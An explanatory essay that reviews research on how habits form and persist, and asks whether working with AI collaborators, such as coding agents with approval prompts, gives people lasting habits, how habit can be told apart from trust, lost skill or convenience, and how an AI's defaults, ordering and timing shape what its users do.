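# Can AI collaborators instill lasting habits in the people they work with?

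## What is a habit, and how does one form?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software for a programmer, working in many small steps. Some steps can do damage, such as deleting files or installing code from the internet, so many agents first show an approval prompt, where the programmer can accept or refuse the step. Someone who works with an agent all day may see dozens of these prompts, all with the same layout and buttons. In the first week, the programmer reads each command and thinks about what it would do. A month later, the programmer may reach for the accept key before reading anything.

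Can AI collaborators, meaning AI systems that share a task with a person over many sessions, change how that person works in ways that last after the AI is gone? If they can, how well do people oversee an AI when they learned their checking routines while working with it?

### Habits and goal-directed actions

Psychologists define a habit as a learned link between a cue and an action, in which the cue triggers the action with little thought about its result. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers anything a person does often. The cue can be anything that reliably comes before the action, such as a place, a time of day, the step just finished or a prompt on a screen. Psychologists usually measure a habit's strength by its automaticity, the degree to which the action starts without a deliberate decision.

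In *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) point out that other psychologists have used "habit" to mean a behavior, a tendency to act, or automaticity. They prefer to define it as a process in which a cue triggers an impulse to act. They distinguish the impulse from the behavior because people don't always act on an impulse. Someone with a habit of checking their phone reaches for it when a notification arrives. If they are trying to cut down, the notification still produces the urge, but they reach for the phone only if the urge is stronger than their resolve at that moment. An approval prompt is similar to a notification in that it appears on a screen in the middle of something else, and one quick movement dismisses it.

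A goal-directed action, by contrast, is one a person takes because they expect and want its result. It can look the same as a habit from outside. A programmer who accepts a command because it looks safe presses the same key as one who accepts it because the box appeared, but the two would act differently if the result lost its value. In the standard test for habit, called outcome devaluation, researchers make the result worthless and check whether the action continues.

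*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a test for habit in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Separately, the experimenter gives it pellets followed by an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike them. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers anything, so the rat cannot learn afresh what pressing brings. A rat that was pressing to get pellets now presses less, while one that was pressing from habit carries on, even though it would refuse a pellet if offered one.

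With repetition, control of an action passes from its result to a cue. At first, the programmer at the approval prompt presses accept because they know it lets the work go on, and they want that. But every press also happens in front of the same box, in the same program, after the same kind of pause, and each repetition slightly strengthens the link between that scene and the key press. The programmer has a reason to attend to the choice while the outcome is in doubt, but after it has come out the same way many times, there is little left to learn and their attention drifts. Eventually the scene is enough to start the movement. In Bouton's account, which he built from experiments on rats, the knowledge of what the action achieves remains in memory alongside the link from cue to action, which suppresses that knowledge while the cue is present.

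Bouton was once driving to the laboratory when he realized that it was Sunday and that he had set out for the grocery store. He still had that goal once something made him notice it, and he got to the store.

A habit can also cover only part of an action. Gardner and colleagues distinguish the habit of starting an action from the habit of carrying it out. For example, waking up may prompt someone to shower without deciding to, and each step of the shower, such as turning on the water, then cues the next. Either part can be automatic while the other stays deliberate. One programmer might habitually open every new code change the moment it arrives, then read it with care. Another might deliberately decide to review a change, then scroll through it in a fixed order, pausing at the same places and skipping the same files. Habits of starting affect how often an action happens, while habits of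 carrying it out affect how it is done.

The distinction also answers a common doubt about whether anything as complicated as professional work can become a habit. Gardner and colleagues argue that the complexity lies in carrying out the work. A cue can start a complicated activity just as it starts a simple one, and the person then thinks through the rest.

### How long it takes

The best-known measurement of habit formation comes from University College London. In *How are habits formed*, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010) recruited 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students. Each chose a healthy eating, drinking or exercise behavior they did not already do and tied it to a once-daily cue, for example eating a piece of fruit with lunch or going for a fifteen-minute run before dinner. For 84 days they reported on a website whether they had done it, and rated statements such as "I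 do without thinking". Seven of these ratings made up an automaticity score from 0 to 42.

Lally and colleagues collected enough data from 82 people to fit a curve to each person's scores. They fitted the curves separately because a group average can have a smooth shape that no individual's scores show. The curve fitted well for 39 people, whose median time to reach 95 percent of the plateau was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254 days.

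A simplified form of the curve is

A(t) = a(1 − e^(−kt))

where A(t) is automaticity after t days, a is the plateau and k sets the speed. If a person reaches 95 percent of the plateau on day 66, then e^(−66k) = 0.05, so k = ln 20 / 66, or about 0.045 a day. With that value automaticity stands at about 36 percent of the plateau on day 10 and 60 percent on day 20. The first day contributes more than 4 percent of the plateau and the sixty-first about 0.3 percent. Half the climb is over in roughly 15 days.

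The equation Lally and colleagues fitted, y = a − b·e^(−cx), has one more constant because people did not start from zero. The median values were a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042. Combining them gives a starting score of 5 and a curve that reaches 44 percent of its plateau on day 10, 63 percent on day 20 and 95 percent after about 68 days. These figures are rough, since each median may come from a different person. The extra constant mainly raises the early part of the curve.

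The 66-day figure comes from estimates for 39 people, a quarter of which were 102 days or more. The study lasted only 84 days, so the 254-day figure is an extrapolation from the fitted curve. The scores are participants' own ratings of how automatic the behavior felt. The participants were volunteers who had chosen a habit they wanted, yet about half did not perform the behavior consistently enough to form it. Missing a single day did little to disrupt the process. The score fell by 0.29 points on average and rose almost as before once the person resumed. The median was 91 days for exercise, 59 for drinking and 65 for eating, but with so few people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

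*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Across the 12 studies that could be pooled, habit scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations from before an intervention to after it, with large differences between studies. Only four of the 20 measured how long a habit took to form. The median was 66 days in Lally's study and 59 days in another, where only 23 percent of participants reached the threshold for a habit. A study of daily stretching found means of 106 days for morning stretchers and 154 for evening stretchers. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. The review rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias, but the evidence is strong enough to reject the popular rule that a habit takes 21 days, which goes back to Maxwell Maltz's self-help book *Psycho-Cybernetics*. On the simplified curve, a typical person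 is about 61 percent of the way up at day 21.

The shape of the curve is also debatable. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, report that when the researchers in the stretching study tried Lally's kind of curve on their 42 students, it fit moderately well for only 48 percent. An S-shaped curve worked for every student. Because an S-shaped curve rises slowly in the first days and steepens later, the claim that most of the change happens early depends partly on which equation a researcher chose.

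Buyalskaya and colleagues measure habits from records of what people did, without questionnaires. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) uses more than 12 million check-ins at a chain of gyms and more than 40 million occasions on which a sensor recorded whether a hospital worker cleaned their hands. For each person, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the behavior from its context, such as the day of the week, the time since the last visit, or whether the worker was entering or leaving a room. A person becomes easier to predict as a habit forms, and the researchers count the habit as formed when predictability levels off. Gym habits took months to form, and handwashing habits took weeks. The Chen Institute's article for the general public, *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*, puts the averages at about six months and a few weeks.

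The same data allowed a rough devaluation test in reverse, with the reward increased instead of made worthless. Gym members whose visits were more predictable responded less to a program that encouraged people to come more often. Habit could explain this, but so could a settled weekly routine that leaves little room for extra visits.

### Cues that come many times a day

Most of these studies measure habit formation in days. Lally's volunteers had to choose a cue that occurred exactly once a day, so 66 days meant at most 66 repetitions. An AI collaborator can present the same cue hundreds of times a day. If every repetition counted equally, a programmer who saw 60 approval prompts a day would have a nearly complete habit by the second day.

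The handwashing records are the nearest thing to evidence on whether more frequent repetition forms a habit proportionally faster. They cover 5,246 workers in 30 hospitals over about a year, with about 7,600 recorded opportunities per worker, or about 21 per calendar day, including days off. At that rate, there are around 440 opportunities in three weeks. So the handwashing habit took less time to form than Lally's fruit and water habits, but probably several times as many repetitions. More frequent repetition seems to speed up habit formation, but by much less than it would if only the number of repetitions mattered.

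That comparison has several problems. Cleaning one's hands is quicker and simpler than going for a run, the two research teams measured habit differently, and workers did not clean their hands at every opportunity. To keep the statistics reliable, Buyalskaya and colleagues also left out workers who cleaned their hands on more than 80 percent of occasions, who may have had the strongest habits. Some of the remaining workers may already have had the habit. In Caltech's version of the article, Buyalskaya acknowledges this and says her team treated the arrival of the sensor badges as a shock, after which workers may have had to rebuild the habit.

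Laboratory work offers weak evidence that habits can form faster. According to Buyalskaya and colleagues, neuroscientists train simple motor habits in anything from under an hour to several hours. But there is little evidence that such short training makes people keep performing an action after its reward has lost its value, and Bouton cites several experiments that failed to show a habit in people at all. A direct test would have two groups repeat the same action the same number of times, one within a day and the other over two months. None of the studies described here did that. For now it is reasonable to think that a frequent prompt can produce a habit in weeks, but the claim that it can do so in days is a guess.

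A simple act can also have many cues. McCloskey and Johnson (2019), in *Habits, Quick and Easy*, contrast jogging, which might have one cue a day, with phone checking, which the same person may be cued to do while making coffee, in the bathroom and at lunch. They surveyed 459 people about 25 behaviors, from handwashing to texting while driving. People rated a behavior as more automatic when they did it more often, did it in a more stable setting or found it more rewarding, and each association was independent of the other two. The survey relied on self-reported automaticity, and because it measured everything at one time, it cannot show whether these factors came before the automaticity or after it. But the same three factors recur in the experiments.

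### Stable settings

If a habit links a setting to an action, it should form more easily when the setting stays the same. Stojanovic, Grund and Fries tested this in *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* (2022) with 95 university students. Each student spent six weeks building a new study habit, such as working through three pages of a textbook. About half had to study in the same place and at the same time of day. The others had to vary both, so that at least their last five places and times were all different. After each session, the students rated from 0 to 10 how automatic it had felt and how closely its setting matched earlier ones.

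The students followed their instructions, with average stability ratings of 8.1 in the stable group and 3.0 in the variable group. Automaticity averaged 4.4 and 3.8, a difference in the expected direction but not statistically significant. The groups also achieved about the same share of each session's goal, at 75 and 73 percent. Both comparisons group students by the instructions they were given.

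The evidence for the claim in the paper's title comes from differences between sessions. When a student rated a session's setting one point more stable, its automaticity was 0.07 points higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This effect came entirely from the stable group, where it was 0.18 points. Stojanovic and colleagues found the same general pattern in 2,368 repetitions logged by users of a habit-building app. However, the same person gave both ratings at the same time, so an unusual day could have lowered both.

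The variable group may also have been an odd test, because its members had to plan a new time and place before every session, and planning is deliberate. They still developed a fair amount of automaticity, which suggests that a habit does not need a fixed time and place. This matters for work with an AI because the software itself provides a stable setting. An approval prompt looks the same in an office, on a train and at a kitchen table.

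### Predictable results

Bouton's experiments suggest that forming a habit depends on more than repetition and a constant setting. His laboratory trained rats to press a lever for pellets while a 30-second tone was on. Pellets became available at random moments, on average 30 seconds apart, so about half the tones ended without one. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still showed no habit, because they pressed less when the pellets lost their value. This was surprising, since rats that press freely through a long session with no tone can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses.

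The experimenters then compared two groups of rats that had the same total number of rewarded presses. One group could earn at least one pellet during every tone, the other during only half of the tones. Only the first group formed a habit, while the second still pressed in order to get the pellet. The result was the same with six-second tones and a much richer supply of pellets. But when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed habits at either rate of reward. Bouton suspects that a moving lever is harder to ignore than a tone, but says he does not fully understand the difference.

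The oldest theory of habit, Edward Thorndike's law of effect, does not explain why reliability matters. It holds that each reward strengthens the link between situation and response, so equal numbers of rewards should produce equally strong habits, but they did not. A more recent theory holds that habits form when the rate of reward no longer depends much on how fast the animal works. Other experiments give it some support, but Bouton doubts that it can account for these results either. He proposes that an animal attends to a signal, and to its own behavior, only while it still has something to learn from them. Once the result is certain, the animal stops attending to what it does, and the action becomes a habit.

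Buyalskaya and colleagues discuss a related theory in which habits depend on how small a person's errors are in predicting a reward. If a reward worth 1 arrives with probability p, the best estimate beforehand is p. That estimate is off by 1 − p when the reward comes and by p when it doesn't, so the average error is 2p(1 − p). This error is largest, at 0.5, when the reward comes half the time. It falls to 0.18 when the reward comes nine times in ten, and to 0.02 when it comes 99 times in 100.

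At the approval prompt, a programmer whose agent was wrong half the time would keep deciding whether to accept each command. An agent whose commands are fine 99 times in 100 provides close to the conditions in which the rats formed habits. If people are like rats in this respect, a habit of approving will form more readily as agents become more dependable. Accepting a command also brings an immediate reward, because the work continues whether the command was good or bad. The harm from a bad command often shows up later, when the programmer can no longer learn much from it about the key press. This extrapolates from rats pressing levers for food to programmers approving commands, and it needs its own evidence.

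### Why lasting depends on the cues

Bouton's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a behavior becomes fixed with enough practice. Some theorists have built this idea into their models, in which habit learning erases the goal-directed knowledge that came before it.

In one experiment, rats had a little training in pressing a lever for pellets in one box, enough for a goal-directed action. They then had much more training in a second box that looked, felt and smelled different, until the pressing became a habit. The experimenters then made the pellets unpleasant in both boxes. The rats kept pressing in the second box out of habit, but they pressed less in the first, where their pressing again depended on whether they wanted the pellets. Other rats had the same training and were then tested in a third box, where they had never pressed the lever, and their pressing was goal-directed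 there too. In this experiment, goal-directed action carried over to a new box, while the habit stayed tied to the box where it had formed.

A surprise could also interrupt the habit, even in the same box. Just before the test, some rats unexpectedly got half an hour to eat a type of pellet unrelated to the lever, and they went back to treating the lever as a means to an end.

Habits can also return after they have stopped. Bouton's group trained rats for a long time to press a lever in one box, then let them press without reward in another box until they stopped. When the rats were put back in the original box, they started pressing again, and did so out of habit.

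People show something similar. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* (Thomas, Poortinga and Sautkina, 2016) describes an experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate far more stale popcorn in a cinema than people with weak habits did. In a darkened room they did not associate with popcorn, the difference disappeared. The setting can also be software. Stojanovic and colleagues cite a study in which Facebook users posted less after the company redesigned the site, and the drop was largest among those who had posted most.

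Whether a habit lasts depends partly on whether its cues last, so one habit may outlast another that was equally strong and learned from the same AI over the same months. A programmer who has learned to accept approval prompts without reading them might move to an agent that never shows any. Nothing would then trigger the habit, and an observer would see no trace of it. But if the programmer has learned to approve any change that passes its automated tests, that habit can continue after the AI is gone, because a passing test looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

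Gardner and colleagues conclude that unused habits can weaken without disappearing. Some drivers whose usual road closed for a while quickly went back to driving once it reopened, and people who have changed their diet report that months later they still struggle to avoid lapses in familiar places. By the same reasoning, the programmer who moved to an agent without approval prompts might start accepting commands without reading them again on the first day with a new product that has similar prompts.

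Still, people can overrule their habits. Gardner and colleagues find no compelling evidence that a habit keeps overriding a strong contrary intention over the long run. They argue that laboratory tasks make habits look more powerful than they are, partly because the tasks give people too little time to stop themselves. Habits are most likely to prevail when a person is tired or distracted, or has no particular wish to act otherwise. Someone who has no reason to distrust an agent and many prompts left to get through that day fits this description fairly well.

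### Moving house and moving office

If habits depend on familiar cues, a large change in a person's surroundings should weaken those habits for a while. Psychologists call this the habit discontinuity hypothesis, and most of the evidence comes from studies of commuting.

Thomas and colleagues used a survey of 18,053 people, weighted to represent the UK population, to compare how long people had lived at their current address with whether they drove to work alone. After adjusting for age, sex, income, social class and urban or rural location, the predicted probability of driving was 0.54 one month after a move, 0.60 at twelve months and 0.64 at ten years. Most of the rise came in the first year, which fits with old routines breaking and new ones forming after a move. People with stronger environmental views drove less, but only if they had moved recently, and the effect faded over time. People's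 values seem to have influenced how they traveled more when the old routine was gone.

The survey compared different people at one point in time instead of following the same people through a move. Those who had just moved may therefore have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not account for, such as how close they lived to a station. Buyalskaya and colleagues consider it an open question whether such effects come from missing cues or simply from new prices and opportunities.

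A study of a workplace move avoids part of this problem. When the conservation charity WWF-UK moved its offices, Thomas and colleagues measured how habitual the staff's way of traveling to work was before the move, and again one week and four weeks after it. Habit strength fell among all the staff, including those who kept traveling in the same way, so new prices or a better bus route cannot be the whole explanation. But the study followed staff for only four weeks after the move, and travel habits can form again around a new route. A programmer who changes employers, or whose team replaces one coding agent with another, probably gets a similar chance to change habits, which may end within months as the new tools supply their own cues.

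## How can a habit be told apart from trust, lost skill or convenience?

A developer has worked with the same coding agent for a year. She now accepts its first draft of a change without reading it, which she never used to do. This may be a habit, but her key presses would be the same under at least four other explanations.

She may have calibrated trust in the agent, trusting it as much as its record warrants because its last few hundred drafts were fine. She may have lost the skill of finding faults in code, so reading it no longer helps her. Her preferences may have changed, so that she now cares more about saving effort than about knowing every line. Most of what people call convenience is this kind of change. Or she may be following a convention that suits this agent, in which it writes a rough draft, tests it and repairs it, and she reads only the final version.

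The table sets out what an observer should expect in each case.

| Cause | The AI is gone | The AI becomes unreliable | The cue appears in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | The action stops if its cue went with the AI, and continues if something else supplies the cue | The action continues for a while, even though the person knows | The action may start again, more weakly if the surroundings are very different |
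| Calibrated trust | The person judges the next source of work on its own record | The person checks more once they notice | The response depends on what the person knows about the new system |
| Lost skill | The person tries to do the task and does it worse than before | The person checks but misses faults | The person does badly there too |
| Changed preference | The person looks for another way to get the same benefit | The action continues while the benefit outweighs the errors | The response depends on whether the benefit is still there |
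| Convention | The person may be confused at first, then adapts to the next partner | The person changes the routine if it stops working | The response depends on how the new partner works |

Taking the AI away does not separate these causes well. If the developer starts reading every draft once a human colleague writes them, she may have had a habit whose cue is now gone, well-founded trust in the agent, or a convention with the agent that the colleague doesn't share. Testing her with an unreliable AI is more informative, because only a habit should keep her accepting drafts when she knows they are bad, is able to find the faults and wants to find them.

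The causes can also occur together. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes an experiment in which people chose partners to interact with. The more a partner had rewarded them in the past, the more they liked that partner and the more often they chose them again, regardless of what they now knew about the partner's value. The same history of rewards had produced both a preference and something like a habit. Some theorists doubt that habit and preference are separate. The psychologist Bernhard Hommel argues that people choose well-practiced actions because they want to act quickly and easily. If he is right, habit is a form of convenience, but it would still matter whether a person can drop the action when it stops being rewarding.

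### Making the result worthless

The outcome devaluation test, which Bouton used on rats, measures whether a behavior continues once its reward is no longer wanted. Tricomi and colleagues published the best-known human version in 2009. When one abstract picture appeared on a screen, pressing a certain key could earn participants M&Ms, and when another appeared, a different key could earn corn chips. After training, each participant ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The pictures then came back, but pressing earned nothing, as in the rat experiments. Someone pressing to get food should now press less for the unwanted snack than for the other one. The second snack serves as a comparison, because a participant who is merely bored or tired would press less for both. People who had trained for one day did press less for the unwanted snack, but people who had trained for three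 days kept pressing for it.

At least three research teams have since failed to repeat that result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, with 304 participants in all. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to either wrist, and the researchers then disconnected the electrode on one side. Practicing 33 times with each signal instead of twice made no significant difference to how far students stopped pressing for the harmless side. A second experiment used loud noise instead of shocks and went up to 96 repetitions. In a third, participants earned coins and then learned that a market crash had made some of them count against their total. They avoided those coins about equally well after 32 repetitions and after 160.

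The other two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure. In New York, the one-day group pressed about 1,900 times during training and the three-day group about 8,600 times. After eating their fill of one snack, the one-day group slowed down by 0.24 presses a second for that snack and sped up by 0.42 for the other, a gap of 0.66. A habit should have made this gap smaller in the three-day group, but it was 0.84. In Amsterdam, the gap was about 1.4 in both groups. In each city, the data favored, by nearly four to one, a model in which extra training had no effect.

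Participants in all five experiments still sometimes responded for outcomes they no longer wanted. De Wit and colleagues point out that the test cannot identify the cause, because strong habits and weak goal-directed control produce the same behavior. They also caution that longer training might have produced habits. Three days of training, even with thousands of key presses, is short compared with the 66-day median in Lally's study.

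Another test leaves the reward as desirable as ever but changes what the action does to one's chances of getting it. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues report three experiments, each with a plan that they registered before collecting data. Students watched a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. The researchers describe the value of pressing as

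ΔP = P(reward if the person presses) − P(reward if the person does not)

Over three days, each student practiced one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only six. During this training, ΔP was 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so students could earn rewards only by pressing. In the test, ΔP was 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. A student who pressed every second of a two-minute block could now expect about 72 rewards, compared with 108 for one who never pressed.

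If practice makes habits, students should have found the heavily practiced response harder to stop. In the first experiment, with 50 students, pressing fell from around 90 percent of the available seconds to 38 percent for the heavily practiced response and 36 percent for the other. It fell to 62 and 63 percent in an experiment with 57 students, and to 40 and 38 percent in one with 147. None of the differences between the two responses was statistically significant.

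Some students kept pressing throughout the test. Molinero and colleagues had also asked everyone whether pressing caused or prevented the reward, and the students who persisted tended to be those who still thought it caused the reward. They were mistaken, but their behavior was sensible given what they believed. Without their answers, a researcher might have mistaken their persistence for habit.

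Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the snack experiments in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Someone who is full may still want to win corn chips to eat later. Two of the teams that had failed to repeat Tricomi's result noticed that most of their participants hardly adjusted their pressing, and concluded that one day of training had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the food. They reran the task with 107 students, using pictures of gold bars and diamonds that stood for real money, then told each student that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

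This time 71 of the 107 clearly adjusted, and most of the remaining 36 adjusted somewhat. The less responsive students made up 44 percent of the group with one day of training and 23 percent of the group with three, the opposite of what habit learning would produce. Students who rated the costly item as more pleasant also changed their behavior less, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers reanalyzed the two earlier data sets. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so a failure to devalue the outcome probably explains only some of the persistence. The study had no group that ate snacks, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from using money. But it seems right to advise checking that each person knew the result had lost its value and no longer wanted it before calling their behavior a habit.

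### Where habits do appear

None of this means that people lack habits. The cinema experiment with stale popcorn was a devaluation test of a behavior people had practiced for years. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) report in *The Pull of the Past* that habitual popcorn eaters ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, and that their hunger and liking for popcorn made little difference. Indifference to staleness can't explain this, since the effect disappeared outside the cinema. According to a University of Southern California news release, filmgoers who had to eat with their non-dominant hand ate much less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, even if they had strong habits. Switching hands doesn't change the taste, but it interrupts a practiced movement and probably makes people pay attention.

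Laboratory researchers have had more success detecting habits when they give people very little time to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) summarizes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days and another for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When participants had to answer quickly, the heavily trained group pressed the old key more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a bias toward the more practiced behavior in responses made after about half a second to a second. The bias had largely disappeared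 by three seconds. On this evidence, people can have a habit and still behave flexibly when they have time to think.

But time pressure does not make the devaluation test good at detecting habits. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026), two groups completed the same 1,440 training trials over six days. The 28 people in one group were then told that some of the correct responses had been swapped. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right on 64 percent of the swapped trials and 89 percent of the unchanged ones, and they gave the old responses less often when they had more time. The 29 people in the other group had to stop responding to pictures that led to a devalued outcome. Even at the shortest times, they held back on about 83 percent of those trials, and their slips did not become less common with more time. After an adjustment for how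 often people responded at all, extra time helped a little, but far less than in the swapping task.

So the same training can appear to produce a habit in one test but not in another. This may be because people find it easier to hold back a practiced action than to replace it with a different one, an explanation that both Molinero's and Vázquez-Millán's teams take from work by Du and Haith. If that applies to approval prompts, a programmer might find it easier to pause before pressing anything than to quickly press "refuse" instead of "accept". In Rafei's study, participants' scores on which picture led to which outcome had dropped from 93 to 79 percent by the end of training, and those who remembered less tended to make more slips, so some of what looked like habit may have been forgetting.

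Longer experiments in everyday life may do better. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2024) put a game on people's phones and let them open it whenever they liked to look for gold worth real money. On the third or tenth day the player's warehouse was full, so opening the game cost a little and earned nothing. The researchers report that this method can induce habits. Molinero and colleagues call the approach promising but want more evidence that it is reliable.

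Outside the laboratory, most researchers measure habits by asking people about them. The usual questionnaire has 12 items covering how automatic a behavior feels, how often the person does it and whether it is part of who they are. Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012), in *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, tested a shorter version that keeps only the items on automaticity. Dropping the other items was sensible because someone can do a thing every day and still decide each time whether to do it. Scores on these scales correlate with behavior, such as whether a person picks the healthy or the unhealthy snack.

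The scales ask people to report on something they may not have noticed. Gardner and Tang (2013) had 20 students think aloud while they filled in habit questionnaires, and found problems in 150 of 1,440 answers. Some students weren't confident about whether they acted automatically, and some struggled to recall the cues. *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, their paper, also discusses the possibility that people work out the answer afterward, as when a smoker finds a lit cigarette in their hand, can't remember lighting it, and concludes that they did it automatically. A developer looking at drafts she accepted last week could likewise conclude that she accepted them automatically, when she had thought about each one and forgotten. In de Wit's Amsterdam experiment, people with three days of training were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to, yet their pressing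 was no less sensitive to what they wanted.

### The unread draft

To test the developer, an experimenter first needs to know when reading would be worth her while. Suppose that reading a draft takes r minutes, that a fault which slips through costs c minutes to repair later, that a share q of drafts are faulty, and that she catches a share d of the faults when she reads. Reading saves her time only if

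q × d × c > r

Suppose a person takes five minutes to read an agent's draft, loses an hour for each faulty draft she accepts, and catches every fault when she reads. Reading then saves time only if more than one draft in 12, or about 8 percent, is faulty. If the agent's fault rate rises from 1 to 5 percent, she still saves time by accepting every draft unread. An observer who called her unchanged behavior a habit would be making a mistake that Molinero and colleagues find in earlier contingency experiments, where researchers made an action less rewarding but still worth doing.

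At a fault rate of 20 percent, reading takes five minutes and saves 12 on average. But if she has lost so much skill that she catches only a quarter of the faults, reading saves only three minutes, and she is right to skip it. Lost skill can therefore look like convenience, and both can look like habit.

Suppose the experimenter plants harmless faults in 20 percent of the drafts for a week, tells the developer, and confirms that she believes it. If she had been relying on calibrated trust, she will start reading the drafts and stop again when the fault rate falls. To check for lost skill, the experimenter gives her some faulty drafts and plenty of time, then compares what she finds with what she caught in reviews before she used the agent. To check for a changed preference, the experimenter keeps the fault rate the same and changes her incentives, for example by setting aside paid time for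 reading or making her repair whatever she lets through. If she was saving effort, she will read more. If she was following a convention of waiting for a later, corrected version, she should read the first one once she is told that no other will follow.

In the remaining case, she knows the drafts are bad, can find the faults, has the time and expects no later version, but still accepts when the familiar "finished" message appears. Habit is then the most likely explanation, but only because the others have been ruled out. Changing only the cue would give better evidence. If the experimenter moves the accept button or rewords the message, and she accepts fewer drafts at the same fault rate, the other four explanations don't easily explain the drop. Even this isn't decisive, because moving the button also slows her down and gives her time to reconsider, much as changing hands did for the popcorn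 eaters.

Her behavior may also have more than one cause. Trust could have started it in the first month, and habit could have kept it going since. In that case, she would read more of the drafts after the warning, but not all of them.

### "Habit" in studies of AI use

Research on AI use tends to use the word "habit" more loosely. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their "cognitive habits", by which they mean reflecting on one's own understanding, needing to know why something works, and thinking critically. Students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less of all three in their coursework. The researchers suggest that repeated use teaches students to hand a problem to the AI as soon as they meet it.

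That response would be a habit in the strict sense, with a problem as its cue, but the survey did not test for it. The survey measured how routinely students used AI, which is some evidence of repetition, and how they rated their own thinking. It did not measure whether a particular cue prompted the request to the AI, how automatic the request was, or whether students would still make it when it did not help them. The results fit a habit of offloading, but they also fit the other explanations. A student may reflect less because the AI is usually right, or because reflecting is hard work and the AI lets them avoid it. Students who never much liked reflecting may also have taken to AI more eagerly. The trust questions covered students' attitudes but not how often the AI was right, so they cannot show whether the trust was calibrated.

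In *"Always Want to Use it for Everything"*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) studied dependence by collecting written accounts from 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but their scores as a group on existing questionnaires, many of which borrow from research on addiction, did not indicate dependence. In the participants' own accounts, dependence combined chronic use, a wish for efficiency and a readiness to delegate. Participants also described their abilities declining.

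Those accounts mix several of the five explanations. Chronic use involves the repetition that a habit needs, but people also use things repeatedly because they are useful. Wanting efficiency is a reason for acting, so it points to preference. Wasting abilities would be lost skill, but Milton and colleagues asked people whether they felt this was happening and did not test what they could do. The study is good evidence of how young adults understand their own reliance on chatbots, but it doesn't show that any of them has a habit as psychologists define it, and Milton and colleagues don't say that it does.

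### What would count as a habit

To show that working with an AI has given someone a habit, a researcher needs to identify a cue and show that the person has repeatedly acted in response to it. The researcher also needs evidence that the cue now triggers the action automatically. This evidence can come from response times, from what happens when only the cue changes, or, less reliably, from the person's own report. Finally, the researcher needs to show that the person keeps acting this way when it no longer helps, even though they know this and could act differently.

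Logs from a coding tool can record the cue and thousands of repetitions. Persistence is much harder to establish, because researchers have to make the AI worse on purpose, or observe it when it gets worse on its own, and then find out what each user believed about it at the time. Without that evidence, a change that continues after the AI is gone still counts as carry-over and may matter a great deal, but its cause is unknown.

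## How can an AI collaborator steer what its human partner does?

An AI collaborator can get a person to repeat the same response to the same cue without giving any instructions, because everything it does changes what the person works with and responds to. Suppose a coding agent writes new features but leaves the tests to the developer. Each afternoon she opens the project, finds untested code and writes tests for it. After a month, the agent has changed how she spends her afternoons without anyone deciding that it should.

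### What an AI can change

An AI can change at least five things about a shared task. Each gives the person a cue and invites a response.

| What the AI changes | The cue | The response it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps it takes and which it leaves | An unfinished step, such as code without tests | Doing the step that is left |
| What it shows first | The summary or result at the top | Forming an opinion before reading further |
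| Defaults | A box with the tick already in it | Leaving the tick there |
| When it prompts | A suggestion that arrives at a pause in the work | Dealing with it right away |
| Where it puts shared materials | A file, tool or ingredient within easy reach | Using whatever is nearest |

The order in which people read information can change how much it influences them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon. For each product, participants read the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, then whichever they had not yet seen. They rated the product after each step. The AI summaries moved ratings more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, even though the summaries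 sometimes had more effect on them. The experiment tested only single shopping decisions, so it can't show how people respond after reading many summaries from the same assistant.

Timing has a similar effect on programmers. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant in their code editor offered 229 suggestions. The developers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after saving a finished change to the project's history. They dismissed 62 percent of those that came mid-task. The assistant may also have made different suggestions at different moments, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

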